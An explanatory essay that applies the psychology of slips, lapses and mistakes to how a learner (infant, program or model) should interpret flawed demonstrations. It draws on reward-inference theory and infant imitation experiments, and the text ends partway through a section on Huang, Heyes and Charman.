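# Slips, lapses and mistakes: using the psychology of human error to interpret demonstrations

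## Slips, lapses and mistakes, and what a learner sees in a demonstration

Learning from demonstration means working out how to do a task by watching a recording of someone doing it. The learner may be a child, a robot, a program or a machine-learning model. Demonstrators make errors, so the learner has to decide which recorded actions were intended and whether the intended ones were right. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted everyday errors by where they arise on the way from intention to action, and their categories are directly relevant to that decision.

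In an imaginary office, a clerk handles supplier invoices that arrive by email. The job is to save the attachment in the folder for the right month, type the amount into a spreadsheet, tick the invoice off in a register and archive the email. The firm files invoices by the date printed on them, but the clerk believes it files them by the date they arrive. On 2 April the clerk deals with an invoice dated 28 March, while a program records the events on the screen.

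| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Open email with invoice |
| 09:14:06 | Click "Delete" |
| 09:14:07 | Press "Undo" |
| 09:14:10 | Click "Save attachment" |
| 09:14:14 | Choose folder "April" |
| 09:14:16 | Click "Save" |
| 09:14:25 | Type the amount into the spreadsheet |
| 09:14:31 | Click "Archive" |

The clerk aimed for "Save attachment", clicked "Delete" beside it and undid that within a second. The clerk also forgot to tick the register and, without hesitating, filed the invoice in the April folder, where nobody looking for March's bills will find it. The recording doesn't mark any of these as errors. The click on "Delete" has the same form as a click on "Save attachment", and "Undo" is one more keypress. The forgotten tick left no entry, so archiving the email directly follows typing the amount, as if that were the procedure. A program that replayed these steps would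 delete and restore the email, leave the register unticked and put the invoice in the wrong folder.

### Where the intention fails and where the action does

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, also starts from intention. If the person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary and Reason does not call it an error. If the person did intend to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip when they failed to carry out the plan correctly and a lapse when they failed to remember it. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan itself was probably inadequate, and that is a mistake. The click on "Delete" is a slip, the missing tick is a lapse and the April folder is a mistake.

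Reason also excludes luck from his definition of error. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's later books, gives his working definition of an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris has made no error, and a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has still not played correctly. Similarly, a clerk has made no error if the network drops while he or she is saving a file. If the clerk wrongly aims at "April" and hits "March" by accident, the invoice ends up in the right place because the slip cancelled out the mistake. Reason's 1990 wording, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, covers this case, since it counts a failure of execution as a slip or lapse whether or not the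 plan was adequate. A good result on the screen is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator did what he or she meant to do.

All these definitions depend on intention, which the recorder does not capture. In *To Err is Human*, an American report on medical safety, Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000) describe a slip in which a physician picks the right drug but writes 10 mg while meaning to write 1 mg. A physician who wrote 10 mg believing it was the right dose would have made a mistake, and the two prescriptions would be identical. Kohn and colleagues add that a slip is observable and a lapse is not. A slip does produce an action somebody could see, but seeing the action is not enough to identify it as a slip.

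### Norman's account of how a slip happens

Norman's explanation starts from the schema, an organised unit of memory that holds the know-how for a limited piece of action. In his theory, schemas form a hierarchy, and an intention is the highest, or parent, schema. When the clerk intends to process an invoice, that parent schema activates child schemas for opening the email, saving the attachment and typing the amount. Each of these can have child schemas of its own, down to the movement of a hand on a mouse.

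An activated schema fires only when the current situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. These conditions roughly describe the situation in which the schema should run. For example, the schema for choosing a folder fires when the save window opens. Norman assumes that the more active a schema is, the less closely the situation has to match, and he points out that without this looseness the theory could not account for many of the slips people report.

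A practised person thus has to specify only the top of the hierarchy. In Norman's example, he intends to drive home from the university, and the schemas for steering, braking and keeping to the route run automatically while he talks to a passenger or listens to the radio. He has to attend to the driving only at a few critical points. Most activities take time and people usually have several under way, so schemas for different intentions are active together and have many chances to interfere with one another.

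On this account slips have three sources: the forming of the intention, the activation of schemas and their triggering.

- **Forming the intention.** A person may have the right goal and specify the act too loosely. Someone who means to put the lid back on the sugar bowl puts it on a coffee cup with the same size of opening, because the description guiding the act fits both. Norman puts mode errors here too, in which a person misjudges the state a device is in.
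- **Activation.** A schema that belongs to the task may fade before its turn comes, as when somebody making coffee forgets to put water in the machine. A schema that does not belong may also become active, as in capture errors, where a more practised routine takes over from the intended one.
- **Triggering.** An active schema may fire at the wrong moment or never fire. One person was typing a note to students about when they could meet, with a lunch appointment in mind, and typed "can we eat".

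Norman worked from roughly 1,000 incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, which included only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately. He declined to give percentages because observers notice some errors and miss others. He also held that most slips have several causes, and conceded that a number of his examples would fit under another heading. The clerk's click on "Delete" might come from a loose description of the target ("the button at the left of the toolbar") or from a passing thought about clearing out the inbox, and one line in a log is not enough to tell which. A learner can get from Norman a list of the forms that slips are likely to take, with reasons for expecting them, but not how often they occur.

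### Reason's three levels

Norman deliberately left mistakes out of the 1981 paper. He took the intention as given and set aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. Reason wanted one framework for slips, lapses and mistakes, and built it on three levels of performance that the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished.

Slips and lapses happen at the skill-based level, where a person runs through a routine with little conscious control and no sense that there is a problem. Reason became interested in the subject after a slip of his own, which Darby retells. In the early 1970s Reason was making tea when his cat started howling for food, and he opened a tin and spooned the cat food into the teapot. Making tea and feeding the cat were both automatic routines that involved putting something into a container, and the kitchen was familiar.

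The rule-based level begins when the person notices a problem and has a ready-made solution for it. In Reason's chapter, a rule-based mistake takes one of three forms. The person may misapply a rule that is normally good, like a family doctor who, in the middle of a flu epidemic, fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis. The person may apply a bad rule, like the technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster and habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or the person may fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard operating procedure. The clerk's filing belongs at this level. Filing by date of arrival may be right for ordinary letters, in which case the clerk has misapplied a good rule, or it may be a bad rule that the clerk picked up from a colleague.

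Knowledge-based mistakes occur in new situations, where the person has no rule to apply and has to work out a solution. Reason illustrates the difference with the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease. A physician who adjusts the dose with the wrong formula makes a rule-based mistake, while a junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease requires adjusting the dose makes a knowledge-based one. The clerk would make a knowledge-based mistake if they received their first invoice in a foreign currency, had no instructions, and decided after some thought to enter the figure unconverted.

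These levels make confidence a poor guide to correctness. Someone making a rule-based mistake thinks they know what to do and acts accordingly. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes mistakes in general as doing the wrong thing while believing it to be right. The clerk chose "April" as smoothly as someone who knew the firm's rule would have chosen "March". Reason regards mistakes as much harder to detect than slips and lapses, partly because the ideal plan is not always obvious, even afterwards.

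A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually well meant, such as skipping the register to save time. A person who makes an error, by contrast, either fails to do what they intended or does not realise that the plan is wrong. In the recording, a tick the clerk forgot looks the same as one the clerk decided to skip.

### Where the two schemes disagree

Norman and Reason classify memory failures differently. In 1981 Norman had no separate class for lapses. His table lists forgetting an intention, skipping a step and repeating a step as slips, under loss of activation. Reason calls memory failures lapses, though he groups them with slips as failures of execution. Norman revised his scheme in the 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, dividing memory failures into slips and mistakes by the level at which they occur. Forgetting to turn off the gas after cooking is a slip,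 because the plan was sound and the cook forgot a low-level step. A mechanic who gets distracted and never finishes tracing a fault has made a memory-lapse mistake, because the forgetting occurred at the level of goals and plans.

Reason's separate word for lapses is more useful to a learner than a single term for both errors. A slip usually puts a wrong action into the recording, while a lapse usually leaves a gap or a repetition, so the learner has to search for them differently.

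The boundary between rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes has also moved. In 2013, Norman defined a rule-based mistake as diagnosing the situation correctly but choosing the wrong course of action, and a knowledge-based mistake as misdiagnosing the situation because of wrong or incomplete knowledge. By these definitions, the doctor who mistook meningitis for flu seems to have made a knowledge-based mistake, but Reason classifies the error as rule-based. Anyone labelling errors in a set of demonstrations would have to choose one convention and keep to it. Some cases will still be hard to label, and HSE warns that an error can be difficult to place in a single category.

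A more basic objection is to the word "error" itself. In *State of science*, a review of six decades of research on human error, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) note that calling something an error requires a judgement about what the correct path was. They report that some researchers began to doubt in the early 1980s that human error was a useful object of study, and they want safety work to look at whole systems rather than individual errors. Their argument is mostly about accidents and blame, and there is still a difference between meaning to click "Save" and meaning to click "Delete". But the argument does apply to the April folder, which is wrong only because the firm has a different rule, one that a learner cannot access if it has seen only the recording.

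### Errors that recur

Reason holds that errors are not random and take recurrent, predictable forms. He lists the idea that they come out of the blue, in highly variable forms, among the myths about the subject. Part of his evidence is that the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. British studies of trains passing signals at danger found that a fairly small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests badly placed or inconspicuous signals more than careless drivers.

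Read and colleagues describe an older case of the same kind, from the Second World War. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated crash landings of the B-17 bomber and found that the flap and landing gear switches were identical and side by side. Busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. He fixed a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge shape to the other, and these errors almost disappeared.

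Reason attributes errors in general to what he calls under-specification. When attention, memory or knowledge leaves an action incompletely specified, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This explanation covers the form errors take but not their timing, so nobody could use it to predict exactly when the clerk will hit "Delete". But if "Delete" sits beside "Save attachment", other clerks will hit it too, so a learner that watches twenty of them should not count on their errors cancelling out.

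### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

A learner can use a demonstration in two broad ways. It can learn to copy what the demonstrator did in each situation, or it can try to infer the demonstrator's goal and choose its own actions to reach it.

The standard form of copying in machine learning is behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning. The demonstration becomes a set $D$ of pairs $(s, a)$, where $s$ is the state (here, what is on the screen) and $a$ is the action the person took in it. The learner then fits a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule for choosing actions with adjustable parameters $\theta$, so as to make the average mismatch with the recorded actions as small as possible:

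$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. The method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the data directly show the right action for a state. In the clerk's recording, the open email appears twice, once before "Delete" and once after "Undo". If the screen looks the same both times, the data contain two different actions for one state, and a policy that matched the frequencies in this single recording would click "Delete" half the time in that state.

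Choosing more skilled demonstrators only partly helps. They make fewer mistakes caused by gaps in their knowledge, but Norman observes that they tend to slip more often than novices because they work automatically and pay less attention to each step.

The best-known technical form of inferring the goal is inverse reinforcement learning. In a driving example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features of the expert's route that matter. Formally, it seeks a reward function $R: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{U} \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives a number to every combination of a situation in $\mathcal{X}$ and an action in $\mathcal{U}$, such that the demonstrated behaviour scores well. Such a learner has a reason to disregard the click on "Delete", because the clerk reversed it and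 the email ended up where it started.

The problem has no unique answer, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Filing by printed date and filing by date of arrival put an invoice in the same folder whenever it arrives in the month printed on it. Only an invoice that arrives in a later month can distinguish the two rules, and the clerk filed that invoice by the wrong one.

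## What each kind of error should change in the learner's conclusions

Suppose the learner has a labelled copy of the clerk's recording, which marks the click on "Delete" as a slip, the missing tick as a lapse and the April folder as a mistake. The learner should adjust its conclusions differently for each error.

The clerk did not choose to delete the email, so the slip is almost no evidence of what the clerk wanted, and the learner should not imitate it. The correction is much better evidence, because the clerk saw the result of one action, rejected it and picked a replacement. Screen recordings rarely contain a more direct sign of what someone wanted.

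The lapse has no bearing on whether the procedure requires the tick. A learner that makes no allowance for forgetting will wrongly treat a single recording without the tick as proof that the step is optional. Suppose, for illustration, that clerks forget a required tick 3% of the time and skip an optional one half the time. One recording without the tick multiplies the odds that the tick is required by 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, while each recording with it multiplies them by 0.97/0.5 = 1.94. Five recordings with the tick are then enough to outweigh one without it.

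The mistake needs the most care. The learner should not copy the choice of "April", but it can still use the clerk's goal, which was to put the invoice where the firm would look for it. A learner that knows about the clerk's false belief can keep that goal and choose "March". A mistake shows what a person does in the situation they think they are in, so the learner should connect the action with that situation, not the real one.

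*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that infers goals from failed plans. In one of its puzzles, an agent wants a gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent should first collect two more keys, but it uses the one it has on the nearer door and can then never reach the gem. The program models agents as planning only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can still infer which gem the agent wanted. Earlier plan-recognition methods assumed that the goal was always achievable, so they could not infer a goal that the agent had made unreachable.

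### One invoice, three explanations

Real recordings come without labels, so the learner has to infer the error and the goal together. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, allows this:

$$P(g, b, e \mid a, c) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(b)\,P(e)\,P(a \mid g, b, e)\,P(c \mid e)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $b$ is what the clerk believes about the invoice, $e$ is whether the clerk slipped, $a$ is the folder the invoice went into, and $c$ is whether the clerk then undid the move and chose another folder. The learner computes the right-hand side for every combination of $g$, $b$ and $e$, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

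The numbers in this example are invented. A clerk drops an invoice into a folder called "Pending". The firm has paid the supplier, but the receipt has not arrived. The learner assigns probability 0.8 to the rule that such invoices belong in "Paid", and 0.2 to the rule that they stay in "Pending" until the receipt comes. The clerk knows the rule and wants to follow it. There is a 0.05 chance that the clerk wrongly believes the firm has not paid, and unpaid invoices go in "Pending" under either rule. The clerk drops the invoice into the intended folder with probability 0.98 and into the other one with probability 0.02. After a slip, the clerk undoes the move and refiles the invoice in "Paid" with probability 0.7. In all other cases, the chance that the clerk does this is 0.005.

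| Explanation | Invoice lands in "Pending" | No undo follows | Undo, then "Paid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: the clerk aimed at "Paid" | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0152 | × 0.3 = 0.00456 | × 0.7 = 0.01064 |
| Mistake: the clerk thought it was unpaid | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.0392 | × 0.995 = 0.03900 | × 0.005 = 0.000196 |
| No error: "Pending" was meant and right | 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 | × 0.995 = 0.19502 | × 0.005 = 0.00098 |
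| Total | 0.2504 | 0.23858 | 0.011816 |

Dividing each entry by its column total gives the probability the learner should assign to each explanation. If the clerk doesn't undo the move, the probabilities are about 2% for a slip (0.00456/0.23858), 16% for a mistake and 82% for "Pending" having been right. If the clerk undoes the move and refiles the invoice, they are about 90% for a slip, 2% for a mistake and 8% for "Pending" having been right.

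The slip and the mistake both imply that the invoice belongs in "Paid". The learner gave that rule a probability of 80% at first, 22% after the invoice went into "Pending", and 92% after the correction. If the clerk had put the invoice straight into "Paid", the probability would have risen above 99%, so a demonstration with a corrected slip is weaker evidence than one with no error.

Suppose instead that the learner finds out the error was a mistake: the clerk's screen still showed the invoice as unpaid, and the clerk believed it. Both rules now predict "Pending" with the same probability, 0.98, so the action no longer counts against the "Paid" rule and the learner goes back to 80% and 20%. The action still shows where this clerk puts unpaid invoices, which is the part of the procedure the clerk was actually demonstrating.

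### How much depends on the undo

Before the undo, the odds are about 15.5 to 1 against a slip (0.2352 to 0.0152). The undo multiplies the odds of a slip by the ratio of the two undo rates, 0.7/0.005 = 140, which makes them about 9 to 1 in favour. The undo rates affect the result only through this ratio, and the next table shows how the conclusion changes with it.

| Undo rate after a slip | Undo rate otherwise | Ratio | Slip | Mistake | No error |
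|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.005 | 140 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 70 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 35 | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | 56% | 7% | 36% |
| 0.70 | 0.07 | 10 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Halving the rate at which clerks correct their slips hardly changes the learner's conclusion. The conclusion is more sensitive to the rate at which clerks undo actions that were not slips, because that rate starts so close to zero. If clerks often undo things for other reasons, such as to compare two folders or because they have changed their minds, the learner will conclude that "Pending" was probably right. Anyone using this method should therefore measure the second rate, which is easy to overlook.

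The example is also too simple in giving mistakes and correct actions the same undo rate, because a clerk may notice after a few seconds that the supplier has been paid. If clerks corrected 10% of their mistakes in this way, the probabilities after an undo would be about 69% for a slip, 25% for a mistake and 6% for no error. The learner would be less sure what had gone wrong, but its confidence in the "Paid" rule would rise slightly, to 94%.

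So rough estimates may be good enough if the learner considers the right kinds of error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found something similar with simulated people who had systematic biases such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism. A learner that treated these people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. When the learner assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than when it assumed noise.

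Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they like speed. A driver who plans only a short way ahead and likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals that preference.

### People make these inferences too

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested whether people allow for different kinds of error when they guess what somebody wants. In their model, an agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead (a mistake), or carry out an action it did not plan (a slip).

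In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent pursue one of three gems and said at intervals which gem they thought it wanted. In the second, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. The random-noise model, which assumes that people usually pick better actions and err at random, did worse overall but slightly better on the gem sequences that contained only wrong actions.

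The difference was clearest when the agent made a mistake. In one sequence, the agent used up a key on the first of two doors to the red gem and could no longer reach the gem. People concluded at once that the agent wanted the red gem. The random-noise model lowered the probability that the goal was the red gem and raised the probability that it was the yellow one, the only gem still within reach without a key.

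In another sequence, the agent stacked "paer" and later rearranged the blocks to spell "pear". People had a list of possible words that did not include "paer", so they settled on "pear" as soon as all four letters were up and learned little from the correction. In the invoice example, "Pending" is a valid folder, so the learner has to rely mostly on the correction to recognize the error.

When the participants saw a sequence with a mistake in it, they noticed that something had gone wrong 81% of the time with the gems and 70% with the words, but they correctly identified wrong actions only 20% of the time. A learner may likewise get the goal right without being sure what the error was.

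### Armstrong and Mindermann's objection

The invoice calculation assumed that clerks nearly always do what they intend. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the inference cannot be made without some assumption of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the reward function, which represents what the person wants. $p$ is the planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. The person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$, and the learner's task is to infer $R$ from $\pi$. They assume $\pi$ is fully observed, so the difficulty they describe does not come from a shortage of data.

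Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof is one line, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives meets this condition. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. For example, a clerk who files every invoice correctly might be trying to misfile them all and failing each time.

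The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the clerk, these are:

- The clerk wants nothing and simply produces these clicks.
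- The clerk wants to produce exactly these clicks, including "Delete" and "Undo", and succeeds every time.
- The clerk wants to avoid every one of these clicks and fails every time.

Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The absurd explanations contain very little else, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. Sensible explanations can also be reversed. For any planner $p$ and goal $R$, define a reversed planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ then produces the same behaviour from exactly the opposite goal, and takes only a few more symbols to describe.

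A learner that acts on the wrong reward function can do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about regret, the value lost by not following the best policy. If the learner cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

The theorem and the reversed pair are solid, given a reasonable programming language. The argument is weaker where Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases. These are good reasons to think that the sensible explanation is long, but they do not show that something shorter would produce the same behaviour.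 Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, the absurd ones would be only slightly longer. The learner would then be choosing between a goal and its opposite based on a difference of a few symbols, which could change with the programming language.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. In the invoice example, the 0.98 for correct execution is one of these. It rules out a clerk who wants the opposite of everything they do, and the learner could not have learned it by watching clerks unless it already knew what they were trying to do.

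*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much such assumptions help a learner. Simulated demonstrators, some with biases such as overconfidence or a short planning horizon, moved around a grid in search of rewards. The learner tried to infer both the rewards and how the demonstrators planned. One version initially assumed that demonstrators plan almost optimally, then adjusted that assumption to fit their behaviour. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals.

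The learner scored about 86% on average with the starting assumption and about 3% without it. Yet the learner without the assumption was better at predicting behaviour. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72% of the actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the learner with the assumption, which had inferred the rewards far more accurately. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect, and it means that good predictions don't guarantee that a learner has understood the goal.

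Another version first studied demonstrators on tasks whose rewards it already knew, then used what it learned about their planning to infer the rewards of other tasks. It scored about 90%. A learner in an office could do the same, because many invoices have an undisputed folder. By watching clerks file those, it could estimate how often they slip and how often they undo a slip. It would then have to assume that they behave similarly with the disputed invoices.

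These results support the reply, with some reservations. The demonstrators were simulated, and Shah and colleagues lost much of the benefit because their neural network planned imprecisely. With an exact model of an optimal demonstrator, the score was 98%, compared with 87% for the version that used known rewards.

The assumptions also have to be accurate enough, and the theory on this point is mixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error about the reward. Their proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions in the recording. Under a condition that excludes such cases, they obtained a reassuring bound:

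$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right side, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the model $\tilde\pi$. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which roughly requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns them towards vanilla. If the condition holds, improving the model steadily lowers the limit on the error. But the proof also assumes that a learner with a perfect model of the person could identify the reward uniquely, so it applies only if another assumption has already resolved Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

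In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. They call a model robust to a given inaccuracy if the learner still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, for instance one that ranks all policies in the same order. Filing invoices is a very narrow domain, so the error rates in the example are more likely to be adequate than a general model of human wants would be.

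### Treating self-correction as evidence

The other reply is to assume that people's reactions to their own actions reveal what they meant. Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* explores a version of this using expressions of regret. Somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the iPhone. If expressions of regret are truthful, this person prefers the sword.

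The person might still want the sword, intend to lie about it and bungle the lie. To address this, the post proposes letting the person influence which gift they get and repeating the experiment in several variants. If someone always tries to get the sword and always says they are pleased with it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational and like swords. The alternative explanation requires a more complicated planner, one that works properly for getting things and backwards for talking about them. So once the learner assumes that regret is truthful, it can again use simplicity to choose between explanations.

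The post concedes that the assumption depends on context. For example, people praise presents they dislike when the giver is in the room. If the learner needs a long list of such exceptions, the simplicity argument becomes much weaker.

An undo is less exposed to this problem, since people don't click "Undo" to spare a relative's feelings. But an undo is still behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A clerk who wanted the invoice in "Pending", put it there and then moved it anyway would leave the same recording as a clerk correcting a slip. The learner rules out the first clerk only because it assumes that such reversals are rare. Self-correction therefore doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, but it does replace a sweeping assumption about rationality with the modest one that people who see a wrong result and change it usually change it to what they wanted. Researchers can check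 this assumption in a particular program by asking users what they were doing.

This works well for slips and poorly for mistakes. A clerk who wrongly believes that an invoice is unpaid has no reason to move it out of "Pending". A false belief can even produce a misleading correction. Suppose that this clerk slips, drops the invoice into "Paid" and then moves it to "Pending". If the same rates apply in this direction, the "Pending" rule gives the sequence a weight of 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.0028, and the "Paid" rule gives it 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.0043. The learner's probability for the "Pending" rule rises from 20% to about 40%, although the clerk corrected the slip only because of the false belief.

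To deal with mistakes, the learner needs information about what the person knew, or a chance to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that requests extra demonstrations in which the person pays attention to particular features of the task. The learner then treats the person as more reliable about those features than about the rest. The size of that difference is again an assumption, which the researchers tuned using simulated human feedback. A clerk asked to pay attention to whether each invoice has been paid would probably notice the error about this one. But the request wouldn't help if the clerk had the firm's rule wrong, because the clerk would carefully demonstrate the wrong rule again.

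## Infants who copy intended acts and not accidents

Children learn a lot by watching adults before they can ask what an action was for. Psychologists have tested whether children this young copy everything they see, including accidents, or only what the adult was trying to do. In these experiments the adult stages the error, so the researchers know which action a good learner should ignore.

### "There!" and "Woops!"

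In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) had 20 infants watch an adult perform two actions on each of a series of toys, after which the toy did something interesting. The adult said "There!" after an action she meant to do and "Woops!" after one she staged as an accident. The infant then tried to make the toy work. Infants copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. With some toys both actions were intended, so the adult did not always seem clumsy and infants could not do well by leaving out one action of every pair.

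In her doctoral thesis, *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*, Sakkalou (2007) repeated the experiment with 22 infants. Each toy had two parts to move, and after the second action something happened, such as a puppet dancing in a window. The same action was an accident in some demonstrations and intended in others, so a preference for one part could not explain the results. The order of the accidental and intended actions also varied. When the accident came second, the puppet appeared straight after "Whoops!", so an infant who merely linked the puppet with the latest action would have copied the accident.

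Infants copied the adult's intended actions on 68% of trials and the accidental ones on 48%. This is a clear preference, but a program that was equally selective would copy the clerk's accidental clicks on "Delete" too often to be trusted with the invoices.

An English-speaking infant might have learned what "whoops" means, so Sakkalou ran a second experiment with 41 infants and two Greek words, "Nato" and "Ochi". Half the infants heard "Nato" in a satisfied, falling tone after intended actions and "Ochi" in a surprised, rising tone after accidents. For the other half, she swapped the words. The infants copied 75% of the intended actions and 48% of the accidents. Someone watched a sample of the sessions with the sound off, tried to say which actions were accidents, and was right 48% of the time, so the useful information in this experiment was in the voice. Medical Xpress' *English or Greek,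 toddlers watch the tone* (2012) reports that Sakkalou and her research partner Merideth Gattis also concluded in their published study that infants do not need words or facial cues to infer intentions.

On the infant's turn, the puppet danced only if the infant performed the intended action, so some of the preference for that action could have come from practice. Sakkalou therefore looked at the first trial alone. Among the older half of the infants, 63% performed only the intended action and 15% only the accidental one. Among the younger half, the figures were 24% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The older infants did not need practice to favor the intended action, but it isn't clear that the younger ones could tell the two actions apart.

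A later experiment supports this. In *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013) tested 37 infants at 14 months, using the Greek words and a neutral face. Over eight trials the infants copied an average of 5.41 intended actions and 5.05 accidental ones, which is not a reliable difference. Selective copying seems to be still developing between 14 and 18 months, so an average across that range hides the change.

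It is also unclear what the infants inferred from the tone. Satisfied and dissatisfied voices differ in feeling as well as intention, and Sakkalou notes that infants may rely on the contrast between positive and negative feeling. An infant could avoid copying whatever the adult sounded unhappy about without having any concept of an accident. This would still be a good way to discard slips, but it would also discard actions that the adult performed on purpose and then regretted. A learner using this cue would therefore know that something had gone wrong, but not what kind of error it was.

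### Attempts that never succeed

In those experiments the infants always saw the right action alongside the wrong one. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed some infants only the wrong one. He tested 40 infants aged 18 months, in four groups of ten, with five objects made for the study. One group watched an adult complete an act with each object three times. The adult pulled a dumbbell-shaped toy apart, pressed a recessed button with a stick, hung a loop on a prong, lowered beads into a cylinder and fitted a square with a hole in it over a peg.

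A second group saw him try each act three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. A third group saw him handle the objects for the same length of time without attempting any of the acts, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each infant then had 20 seconds with each object.

The infants who had seen only failures completed the act on 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done properly and 20% and 24% for the two control groups. The infants who had seen failures did not seem to find the act by trial and error. They took 5.1 seconds on average, which was not statistically significantly different from the 4.0 seconds taken by those who had seen the full act.

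The adult gave no verbal or facial sign of having failed, so the infants could infer his goal only from his effort and repeated attempts. The repetition may have helped, because three misses on different sides of a button show where the button is better than a single miss does. A learner trained to copy recorded actions would have learned to miss, because none of the attempts it saw succeeded.

Meltzoff then asked whether the movements alone suggested the goal. He showed 30 infants a person whose hand slipped off the dumbbell, and another 30 a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off with the same movements. Afterwards, 60% of the infants who had watched the person pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. He concluded that infants of this age interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

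The 10% is oddly low, though. In the first experiment, 20% and 40% of the infants in two control groups had pulled the same toy apart without seeing anyone try. Those groups had only ten infants each, so the gap may be due to chance, but the machine may also have made the infants less inclined to try.

### Reading the adult or reading the objects

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, proposed that infants could complete the acts without thinking about the adult's intentions. In a failed attempt, the adult brings the beads up to the rim of the cylinder. An infant who sees the beads and the opening together may simply notice that the beads fit inside.

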